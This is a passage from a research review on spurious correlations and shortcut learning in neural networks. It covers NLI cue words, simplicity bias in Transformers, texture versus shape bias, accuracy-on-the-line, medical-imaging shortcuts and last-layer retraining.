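They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, so the director's name and "not" are both spurious, since neither determines the label alone. But the name is irrelevant and has low necessity, while "not" is necessary in many sentences. Word overlap also counts as necessary. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "doctor" with "teacher" in only one of the sentences usually breaks the entailment.

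Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap with an irrelevant feature they added, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis. They balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label. For each feature, they trained RoBERTa-large only on examples with it and tested on examples without it, then did the reverse. Accuracy changed little with the exclamation marks. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in training.

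The model fails on new data because the two groups require different knowledge. High-overlap examples may only require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while low-overlap examples may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. This failure does not come from a shortcut in the usual sense, because there was no misleading correlation to exploit.

The distinction also matters for measurements inside a network. After training on balanced data, the exclamation marks became harder to extract from RoBERTa's internal representations, while overlap stayed as easy to extract. A model needs to represent "not" to interpret "not good", so finding a feature inside a network does not show that the network uses it as a shortcut.

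The term "spurious correlation" therefore covers two kinds of error. A model that uses a director's name relies on something it should ignore, like the classifier that identifies cows by grass. A model that treats every "not" as a sign of contradiction uses a word it needs but has not learned how the rest of the sentence changes that word's effect. A preference for simplicity could cause both errors, since a rule about one word is simpler than a rule about combinations of words. But a learner without that preference could also make the second error if it had seen too few double negatives. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) also disputes the view that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

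### What Transformers learn first from text

The order in which language models learn the statistics of text is direct evidence of a simplicity bias. The lowest-order statistic is how often each token occurs, the next is how often pairs occur together, and higher orders involve more tokens at once. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) altered copies of a text dataset to preserve these statistics only up to a chosen order. Comparing a Transformer's errors on the copies shows which statistics it has learned. Its error on low-order statistics levelled off while it was still learning higher-order ones.

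*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes a test on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and copies saved throughout training. The test text was generated only from the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of neighbouring tokens. If a model learns simple statistics first, its loss on this text should fall early in training, then rise as it learns the richer structure of real language. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), the 2024 study found such U-shaped curves.

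This definition of simplicity fits cue words. The link between "not" and contradiction involves only one word and the label, while overlap requires comparing words across two sentences, and telling who paid whom also requires word order. However, these experiments track how models learn to predict text, and none measured which cue a model later used in fine-tuning. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* also raises the possibility that models simply learn frequent patterns first, and that these may happen to be simple. Separating the two explanations would require text in which a complex pattern is more common than a simple one.

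Transformers may prefer simple functions more strongly than LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites evidence that Transformers are more biased towards functions whose output seldom changes when one input changes. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that this bias can prevent them from learning some logical functions when the inputs are noisy. LSTMs also failed to learn these functions, but because they memorised the training set. The inputs were strings of bits, so the result does not establish how either network treats cue words.

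### Artifacts that still sway large language models

Large language models have learned from far more text than RoBERTa-base, and people often use them without fine-tuning on a dataset like MultiNLI. Both differences should weaken the old shortcuts, but fine-tuning can bring them back. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, large models still had low confidence in the correct answer on HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading.

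Other cues come from the style of a text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subject areas because the two occur together in the training data. Accuracy drops when a familiar structure appears with a different subject. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 4 because their training data are not public, so the drop might have another cause. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tested models that answer from supplied documents. When a document was rewritten in the style of Twitter, GPT-4o was robust in 89% of cases, on a benchmark of examples that had already misled two other models. GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results probably overstate the current problem.

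*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that most of the models it tested favoured "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Unlike the bias in the argument task, this one did not come mainly from negation. It tended to shrink with model size in three families, but it grew with size among the DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

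The evidence on whether explicit reasoning helps is mixed. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested large models mainly on NLI and found that worked examples in the prompt were not enough to prevent shortcuts, but describes step-by-step reasoning as promising. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information that weakened an earlier conclusion. Several models correctly identified this effect, yet still answered that the conclusion followed. Extended reasoning suppressed this bias in one model, Qwen3-32B.

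Reasoning in steps cannot help if the model skips the steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on arithmetic written out in steps, such as subtracting two numbers and multiplying the result by a third. If the third number is zero, the answer is zero regardless of the subtraction. The models skipped the intermediate step more often on problems with this kind of shortcut.

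*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) examines COCONUT, a method that gradually replaces written reasoning with internal signals that nobody can read. The researchers planted cues in the passages of a question-answering dataset. Models trained with cues that pointed to the correct answer had close to 100% accuracy when the cue was right, 13% when there was no cue, and almost zero when the cue was wrong. Errors caused by the cue rose sharply once the internal signals began to replace the written steps. This may mean that written reasoning protects against shortcuts, but by then the models had also trained longer on the planted cues.

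Success without the full question is also no longer clear proof of a shallow shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions, much as Gururangan and colleagues had hidden the premise. Longer reasoning did not significantly raise accuracy, but the models' written reasoning often went beyond simple cues. A good score could therefore come partly from sensible inference about the options.

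Training with rewards can create new shortcuts, though not from every cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent to answer factual questions with a search tool and math questions with code. When some of the factual questions carried a meaningless web-style tag, the agent learned to search whenever it saw the tag. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the tag raised the paper's measure of unnecessary searches by 39.2 points. Training with a code-style tag on the math questions had almost no such effect on one factual test set and only a small effect on another. The two tags look about equally simple, so simplicity does not explain the difference. During training, the agent improved steadily on the factual questions but hardly at all on the math questions, which suggests that it picked up a cue only on tasks where it was improving.

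## Whether measured biases account for failures on new data

If texture bias makes image classifiers fail on new data, classifiers with less of it should fail less. Comparing many trained networks can show whether texture bias and failure vary together, but not whether one causes the other. For example, adding noise to the training images raises a network's shape bias and also prepares it for noisy test images, so shape bias and accuracy on those images could rise together even if neither influenced the other. But if networks with the same bias differ widely in accuracy on new data, something else must account for the difference.

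### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that were trained only on ImageNet and differed only in how they were trained. Earlier studies had often mixed architectures, so a correlation between a bias and accuracy might have come from the architecture. Fifteen of the networks underwent adversarial training at increasing strengths, starting from zero. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image to mislead the network, which must still learn the right answer. Twelve networks used data augmentation and ten used modern training recipes. The rest included networks trained on stylised images and networks trained to match altered copies of the same image.

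They first measured shape bias on the cue-conflict images. For the second bias, they filtered the test images to keep only coarse or only fine detail, then divided the accuracy on the filtered images by the accuracy on the originals. A network with a low-frequency bias of 0.63 keeps 63% of its accuracy when only coarse detail remains. These frequency measures concern detail in the image, so they don't test spectral bias as Rahaman and colleagues define it.

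The third measure was sensitivity to noise. Gavrikov and Keuper added noise of varying coarseness to grey, low-contrast images to find the critical band, the range of frequencies in which noise does the most harm. For people recognising objects, this band is one octave wide (its highest frequency is twice its lowest). Networks have wider bands.

They then tested every network on four groups of images:

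- ordinary photographs, including a newer set that other researchers had collected in the same way as ImageNet's
- corrupted or naturally difficult photographs
- sketches, cartoons, stylised images and other changes of medium
- adversarial attacks that change each pixel by at most half of one of 255 brightness steps.

The comparison of biases with accuracy used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

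No bias predicted accuracy on all four groups. The most regular pattern was that networks with more shape bias did *worse* on ordinary photographs. Six of the 48 networks illustrate how loosely shape bias and the other results are related:

| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Sketches | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
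| Modern recipe (torchvision) | 0.17 | 80.3% | 50.0% | 28.4% | 39.9% |
| Two strong augmentations combined | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
| Added noise | 0.51 | 67.2% | 44.4% | 20.0% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial training, medium strength | 0.54 | 69.1% | 37.5% | 23.1% | 65.3% |
| Stylised images only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |

Three of these networks have a shape bias between 0.51 and 0.54, yet their accuracy on corrupted photographs ranges from 37.5% to 59.5%. The modern recipe improved every score over the original one but made the network slightly more texture-biased.

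Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose with shape bias and then fell. The best results on changes of medium and on adversarial attacks came at a shape bias of about 0.5. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated only with accuracy on changes of medium, and only moderately. The tests for changes of medium include stylised images, whose textures don't match their labels, so some correlation is almost guaranteed.

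High-frequency bias correlated more widely with accuracy, but the correlation is puzzling. Networks that could classify some images using only fine detail tended to do better on every test except adversarial attacks, where they did worse. The gains levelled off quickly, and even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised an average of only 9% of images from fine detail alone. Adversarially trained networks recognised almost none. Part of the correlation may therefore only reflect the difference between those networks, which often do worse on ordinary photographs, and the rest.

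The other measures did less well. When Gavrikov and Keuper considered all the networks together, low-frequency bias correlated meaningfully only with resistance to adversarial attacks. Networks with a narrower critical band did better on ordinary and corrupted photographs but worse against attacks. The centre of the band did not correlate with any of the test results, although an earlier study had linked it to adversarial robustness. Nearly all the networks had about the same peak sensitivity to noise, so that measure could explain little. Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared when Gavrikov and Keuper compared only networks with the same architecture.

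The biases are also less closely related than one might expect if they came from a single preference. Low-frequency bias and shape bias had a correlation of 0.66, which makes sense because outlines survive blurring better than textures do. But the network trained only on stylised images had the highest shape bias, 0.81, and a low-frequency bias of 0.56. The network trained with the original recipe had a lower shape bias, 0.21, but a higher low-frequency bias, 0.63.

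These results make it unlikely that texture bias is the main reason why some ImageNet classifiers generalise better than others. It could still contribute, with its effect hidden by other differences in training. The cue-conflict score is also a disputed measure of which cues networks use, so a better measure might predict more of the differences in generalisation. The 48 networks are not independent, since the adversarially trained ones share nearly all their settings. Gavrikov and Keuper got similar results with a smaller set of Vision Transformers, so the pattern is probably not specific to ResNet-50.

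### Accuracy on familiar data as a predictor

A network's in-distribution accuracy often predicts its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy much better than any of these biases does. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's OOD accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. They first converted the accuracies with the probit function, which maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2. This keeps the trend from curving as accuracy approaches its 100% limit.

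When models' accuracy on new data was plotted against their accuracy on the original test data, the points fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on newly collected photographs. It accounted for 99.0% when the new data were small photographs with artificial fog, and 98.4% when they were satellite images from later years. On camera-trap images from new places, it accounted for 88.1% among pretrained models and 53.6% among models trained from scratch. Changing a model's size, training length or amount of training data moved its point along the same line.

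On small photographs, older methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, showed the same linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data as neural networks did. Those methods don't use gradient descent, so the accuracy a model loses under these shifts is unlikely to be determined by something peculiar to how networks learn.

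Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of the line. Suppose that the examples in each of two classes form a round cloud in a space with many dimensions. On new data, the distance between the two centres shrinks by a factor α and the spread of each cloud grows by a factor γ. For any linear classifier,

probit(accuracy on new data) ≈ (α / γ) × probit(accuracy on familiar data)

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data falls to about 88% on new data, and one with 80% falls to about 72%. Neither model uses a shortcut, and both lose accuracy only because the signal is weaker.

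The theory also assumes that the centres move in a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, such a move has almost no effect on any particular classifier, so the line still holds. A shortcut violates this assumption, because when cows appear on beaches instead of grass, the data move in the direction that a background-based classifier relies on. Miller and colleagues note that the line can fail to hold if someone who knows the models chooses the direction.

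A straight line is compatible with shortcuts. If all the models relied on the same background to a similar degree, the shortcut could lower the whole line without scattering the points. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, without further training, on CIFAR-10 and a newer version of it. Because these networks had not been trained on either set, their training did not favour the original, and the accuracy gap between the two sets was smaller than usual but did not vanish. Part of the usual gap thus seems to come from learning patterns that suit the original data, and part from the newer images being harder for networks, though people do about equally well on both sets.

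### Where the line breaks

Some shifts weaken the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data without any sign of a shortcut. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, a linear fit explained only 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, the figure rose, as their theory predicted, to 93%.

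Results on Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images from several hospitals, are harder to explain. The task is to detect tumours, and the hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph the tissue. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a trade-off within this scatter. They took ten networks already trained on the task and retrained only the last layer of each, many times. For most of the ten, longer retraining raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The trade-off was clearer when they added a penalty that pushes models to rely on different features. When they plotted all ten networks together, the pattern disappeared because the networks differed so much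 in their overall accuracy at the new hospital.

They found similar trade-offs on four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, and another used abstracts of scientific papers, which small BERT models sorted into 172 subjects. The test abstracts came from a different period, and the models that were most accurate on abstracts from the training period were not the most accurate on these. Nobody had deliberately added a cue to this dataset, and changes in the popularity of subjects over time could also explain the result, as could a shortcut.

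Wrong labels can also reverse the relationship. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make OOD accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. Spurious features can have the same effect. In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, some with wrong labels, and tested them on digits whose colours were less closely tied to the label. In-distribution and OOD accuracy were negatively correlated when the networks had memorised the wrong labels, but positively correlated when the labels were clean or training stopped before memorisation.

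Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks that produce a straight line don't test for shortcuts. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and under those conditions the line disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show the line. If they are right, a good score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

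Averages can also hide failures on new data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. Models that were more accurate on familiar X-rays were usually also more accurate on X-rays from a new source, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched the new X-rays for a subset on which the models that were better on familiar X-rays did worse, and found one containing 77% of the images, with a correlation of −0.60. The overall correlation was still positive because those models did so much better on the remaining images.

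A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero in subsets of the most frequently misclassified images, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why it was negative in the chosen subset. The proportion of normal X-rays was almost the same in the chosen subset as in the full set. When the two sets of models came from different architecture families, the strength of the effect changed but the conclusion held.

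The size of such subsets varied greatly between datasets. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3, which shows only a mild tendency for better models to do worse and doesn't mean that the best model did worst.

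Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious correlations, but they infer this from the pattern and don't identify the cue. The reversals could also arise because hospitals label similar X-rays differently. A model that had learned the first hospitals' labelling more closely would then score worse wherever the new hospital's labels differed, even if it used only the lungs in each image.

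Newer vision-language models used without further training, however, had positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the same selected subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues don't count this as robustness, because neither the "familiar" nor the "new" images were part of those models' intended training, and both may have been in the public data they learned from. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents a benchmark of errors that spurious correlations cause in such models, and the highest score was 37.9%. Because the benchmark was built around errors, it doesn't measure how common they are, and its mid-2025 models are well behind those of late 2026.

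### Models that agree in testing and differ in use

The scatter on Camelyon17 is an example of *underspecification*, as described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on an in-distribution test but behave differently on other data. Developers therefore can't use that test to choose among the models.

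D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in their random starting points. Their ImageNet classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but varied much more in accuracy on pixelated ones. Their models for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina also had similar accuracy on images from camera types in the training data, but differed on images from a type that was missing from it.

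Underspecification allows shortcuts, but finding it doesn't show that a model has learned one. Two models may disagree about pixelated images because one uses a fragile cue, or because training never determined how either should respond to pixelation. The variation between runs is also hard to explain in terms of simplicity, as it was for the hundred copies of BERT.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

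In some medical cases, researchers have changed the data rather than relying only on correlations between models. The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained it on X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia and tested it at a third. The chance that it ranked a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without pneumonia was 0.931 at the two familiar systems and 0.815 at the third.

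A drop like this could have many causes, but the scans did contain the information needed for the shortcut, since a network trained to recognise the hospital system got more than 99.9% of them right. Zech and colleagues then selected training scans so that the two systems had equal rates of pneumonia, which meant that knowing the hospital system didn't help predict pneumonia. A network trained on these scans to detect pneumonia did about as well at the third hospital as at the two familiar systems. When they instead made pneumonia ten times as common at one system as at the other, performance rose at the familiar systems but not at the third hospital.

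This is much stronger evidence than a correlation across models, because Zech and colleagues changed how well one cue predicted the label and observed the expected effect. They showed that the link between hospital and disease rate can inflate test results. It is less certain which marks in the image the network used. The metal token on the scan is a plausible candidate, but varying the disease rates can't distinguish it from other differences between hospitals. The experiment also gives no reason to think that the hospital's signature was simpler than signs of pneumonia, because any accurate learner would use the hospital when disease rates are so unequal.

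### Infrared images of tissue

Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, report a case in which simplicity has a larger role. They imaged the same slices of prostate tissue twice, once with infrared light at ten wavelengths and once in colour after applying the standard pathology stain. Infrared light reveals the tissue's chemistry, so those images should contain at least as much information about tumours as the stained ones. Yet ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on infrared images were 76.4% accurate on new patients, compared with 83.9% for networks trained on stained images.

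Missing information doesn't seem to explain the gap. Oh and colleagues trained another network to convert the infrared images into artificial stained images. Classifiers trained on the converted images reached 83.2% accuracy, although every detail in those images came from the infrared data. The number of channels doesn't explain the gap either, because compressing the infrared images from ten channels to three lowered accuracy further.

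Retraining the networks on only the average spectrum of each image, with no spatial detail, lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on stained images but by less than half a point on infrared images. For networks trained on full infrared images, spatial detail raised accuracy by about five points on the training data but not at all on new patients. This is good evidence that the infrared networks made almost no effective use of the tissue's structure.

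Oh and colleagues propose that simplicity bias is the reason. The average spectrum alone gives the right label for 82.6% of the training images, so a network can fit most examples with this simple chemical cue, which leaves little pressure to learn structure during training. Stained images have no colour cue that predicts the label as well. Two findings support this account. On harder examples, networks trained on stained images relied more on texture, while the infrared networks kept relying on the spectrum. When the researchers trained networks on one infrared wavelength at a time, those trained on more informative wavelengths relied less on fine detail.

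The neglect of structure is therefore demonstrated, but its cause is only inferred. Oh and colleagues didn't measure in advance how hard the spectral and structural cues are to learn, as Marty and colleagues did for digits. The results also call for caution because the data came from only 14 patients and because experts assigned the labels by looking at the stained images, which may have favoured the networks trained on those images.

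It is also debatable whether the spectrum is a shortcut, because it reflects real differences between healthy and cancerous tissue and, used alone, reached 76.0% on new patients. The failure is closer to the one in Shah and colleagues' experiment with an unreliable simple feature. In both cases, the networks used a valid but limited cue and missed a better one, which lowered accuracy even without a marked change in the data.

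### Failures that involve no shortcut

Other failures on new data occur even when a classifier has learned the right features. The clearest example is a class missing from training. A classifier trained on ten species will mislabel an eleventh unless it can abstain, however well it recognizes the original ten.

Information can also be lost from the input, for example when a camera is out of focus or a scan's resolution is too low. One way to check is to train a new network on the degraded images. If it also does badly, the features the first network relied on are unlikely to be the main problem.

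Changes in how often each class occurs can lower accuracy even if the examples in each class look the same as before. Suppose a test for a disease is positive for 90% of sick people and negative for 80% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, 85% of all its results and 82% of its positive results are correct. In a clinic where only a tenth are sick, the test responds to the same signs of disease, but those figures fall to 81% and 33%.

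New data may also contain features that training never covered. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls this *diversity shift* and distinguishes it from *correlation shift*, in which familiar features have a different link to the label, as in coloured digits. PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, mainly involves diversity shift. A network trained on the other three styles may fail on sketches because it has never learned what a few pencil lines can represent. This is consistent with Salaudeen and colleagues' finding that the largest subset of PACS on which better models did worse held only 6% of the test images. VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, is less consistent with this explanation. *OoD Bench* also classifies it as mainly diversity shift, but the corresponding subset held 30% of its test images. A single dataset can contain both kinds of shift, so the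 total loss of accuracy does not measure how much of the failure comes from shortcuts.

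## Interventions on training and on network internals

Changing one aspect of training or one part of a network is a stronger test of a common cause than comparing existing networks. If the three failures share a cause, weakening it should reduce all of them.

### Shape bias without robustness

Training on stylised images raises a network's shape bias and makes it more accurate on noisy or blurred photographs. Many researchers had assumed that the first effect caused the second. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* Stylised images make texture uninformative, but they also expose the network to a much greater variety of images. To separate these two changes, they used edge maps, black-and-white tracings of the outlines in a photograph, which remove texture without adding a variety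 of styles.

The experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained on 20 ImageNet classes. All but the baseline trained first on altered images, then on a mixture of altered and ordinary photographs. All the networks, including the baseline, scored about 87% on ordinary photographs, so general ability doesn't explain the differences between them. The table shows their answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and their average accuracy under 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost.

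| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

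Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs. Training on the blended images gave the best accuracy and the fewest shape answers of any altered set, though still twice as many as training on ordinary photographs. Mummadi and colleagues measure shape bias by counting shape answers, which ranks the edge-map network above the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order, but by either measure edge maps greatly increased shape bias without improving robustness. The researchers found the same pattern with 200 classes and with three other architectures. They conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

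*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a case where robustness rose without an increase in shape bias. Geirhos et al. had trained a ResNet-50 on both stylised and ordinary photographs, then on ordinary ones alone. Its shape bias was 20.5%, against 21.4% for a standard ResNet-50, but it did better on corrupted photographs (42.3% against 39.8%) and on sketches, cartoons and other renditions (25.6% against 23.8%).

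Texture bias is therefore unlikely to be the main reason networks fail on corrupted photographs. Texture bias and these failures could still share an underlying cause, because removing texture from the training images can lower texture bias without changing the preference that produced it. The results also provide little evidence about images whose texture belongs to the wrong class, which a network that relies on texture will misclassify however robust it is to noise.

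### Retraining only the last layer

Shah and colleagues found that networks can rely exclusively on the simplest feature, and that neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training fixed this on their datasets. But a network may have learned a complex feature even if its answers don't depend on it. The earlier layers of a classifier compute features, and the last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of them, so a useful feature may be computed but have too little weight.

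To test how well networks had learned to recognise the birds in Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A pretrained ResNet-50 scored 73.8% on its worst group with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. Another network, whose training images included no birds on unusual backgrounds, improved from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the first two had learned to recognise birds almost as well.

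The remedy keeps the trained network's earlier layers fixed and replaces its last layer with one fitted on a small held-out set in which every group is equally common. A penalty pushes the weights of unneeded features to zero. The final weights are the average of fits on ten random balanced subsets. The experiments used ResNet-50s for images and BERT models for text.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
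|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The gain was smallest on MultiNLI, perhaps because a model can't ignore negation as it can a background.

These results contradict the strong claim that networks never learn the complex feature, but not the original experiments. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test that pairs an easy digit with a harder image. When the digit always agreed with the label, the network scored 0% on images where the two halves conflicted, much as Shah and colleagues had found. When the digit disagreed with the label in 1% of the training images, the network with a new last layer could classify the harder half almost as well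 as a network trained on that half alone.

When the digit always agreed with the harder half of the pair, the outcome depended on what that half showed. A new last layer fitted to the network trained on the pairs could still tell coats from dresses. But a new last layer on a network trained only on digits could do so too, with 92.1% accuracy, so features for digits evidently help with clothing. For cars and trucks, the digit-only network reached 61.4%, and the network trained on the pairs did about as well, so it had probably learned little about vehicles. The strong claim therefore holds best when the shortcut has no exceptions and is much easier to learn than the core feature.

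*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that networks learn complex features but learn the simple ones "over and over again", which amplifies them. Suppose ten units in the next-to-last layer respond to the background and one responds to the bird, each with an activation of 1. A weight of 0.1 on each background unit gives a total output of 1 with a weight norm of 0.32, while the bird unit needs a weight of 1 to give the same output. Training that favours small weights will then favour the background, although the network has learned both features. A penalty based on this idea, applied to the last layer, improved on earlier methods by up to 3% on out-of-distribution benchmarks.

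Fixing a network by retraining its last layer is harder than the Waterbirds results suggest. Without pretraining on ImageNet, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. When the network was pretrained on ImageNet but not trained on Waterbirds, a new last layer reached 88.7%. Much of what the network had learned about birds therefore came from ImageNet. On CelebA, a larger dataset, the method worked without pretraining, raising worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

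Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 73.8% on the normal task. When they removed all training images in which the bird and background conflict, it was 36.1% on the reversed task and 38.4% on the normal one. The two tasks then have the same training images and labels, so these last two scores together imply that the network followed the bird in about half of the conflicting test images. So a pretrained ResNet-50 seems to have no strong general preference for backgrounds, unlike the untrained networks that Hermann and colleagues started from.

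Retraining only the last layer had a weaker effect on texture bias. Training a new last layer on stylised images raised the shape bias of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81% reached by training the whole network. Accuracy on corrupted photographs fell from 39.8% to 36.7%, another case in which shape bias rose while robustness fell. Training the last layer on both stylised and ordinary images raised shape bias to 30.6% and accuracy on corrupted photographs to 40.7%.

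Mummadi and colleagues produced a larger change by tuning only the normalisation layers. Tuning on stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400, and tuning on blurred images raised accuracy under blur from 43% to 77%. The filters were left unchanged, so they already contained much of the information that the networks had not been using.

In all three failures, in images and in text, the network thus had information about the core feature that it didn't use. This similarity doesn't show why the shortcut received so much weight. For each task, the researchers chose data that broke the link between one known cue and the label. Such data should reduce reliance on the cue whether the network relied on it for its simplicity, strength or predictivity.

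### Where shortcuts sit in a network

If one process inside networks produces shortcuts, different shortcuts might involve the same layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) compared three shortcuts: a digit watermark in the corner of small photographs, the background in Waterbirds, and gender as a cue to hair colour in CelebA. For each, they built a clean dataset in which the cue was independent of the label and a skewed one in which it nearly always matched.

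They divided each network into six blocks, from the first layer to the last, and trained two copies side by side. One copy learned entirely from clean or entirely from skewed data. The other shared some of its blocks with the first, while its remaining blocks learned from the opposite kind of data. Because all the blocks trained together, each could adapt to its neighbours. The researchers measured every error rate on clean test images and calculated two quantities for the first few blocks of a network:

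encoding = error with every block trained on skewed data − error with these blocks trained on clean data and the rest on skewed data

forgetting = error with these blocks trained on skewed data and the rest on clean data − error with every block trained on clean data

Encoding is high when the early blocks make the shortcut easy for later blocks to use. Forgetting is high when the early blocks have lost information about the core feature that later blocks can't recover even from clean data. The table gives the rounded share of encoding that each part of the network adds, for a pretrained ResNet-18 and a pretrained DeiT-Ti (a small vision Transformer).

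| Network and shortcut | Blocks 1–3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, watermark | 39% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, background | 37% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, gender | 7% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| DeiT-Ti, watermark | 81% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| DeiT-Ti, background | 51% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| DeiT-Ti, gender | 16% | 19% | 59% | 7% |

Networks encode the watermark in early layers, the background in intermediate layers and gender in late layers. This order is plausible because the watermark, a small digit in a fixed corner, takes less processing to detect than a person's gender. No single block accounts for the whole effect of any shortcut.

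The last layer's role is more consistent. When the skew was strong, training only that layer on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error for all three shortcuts and four architectures. For the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, error fell from 18.2% to about 7.4%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from how the last layer used the features, which agrees with the success of last-layer retraining.

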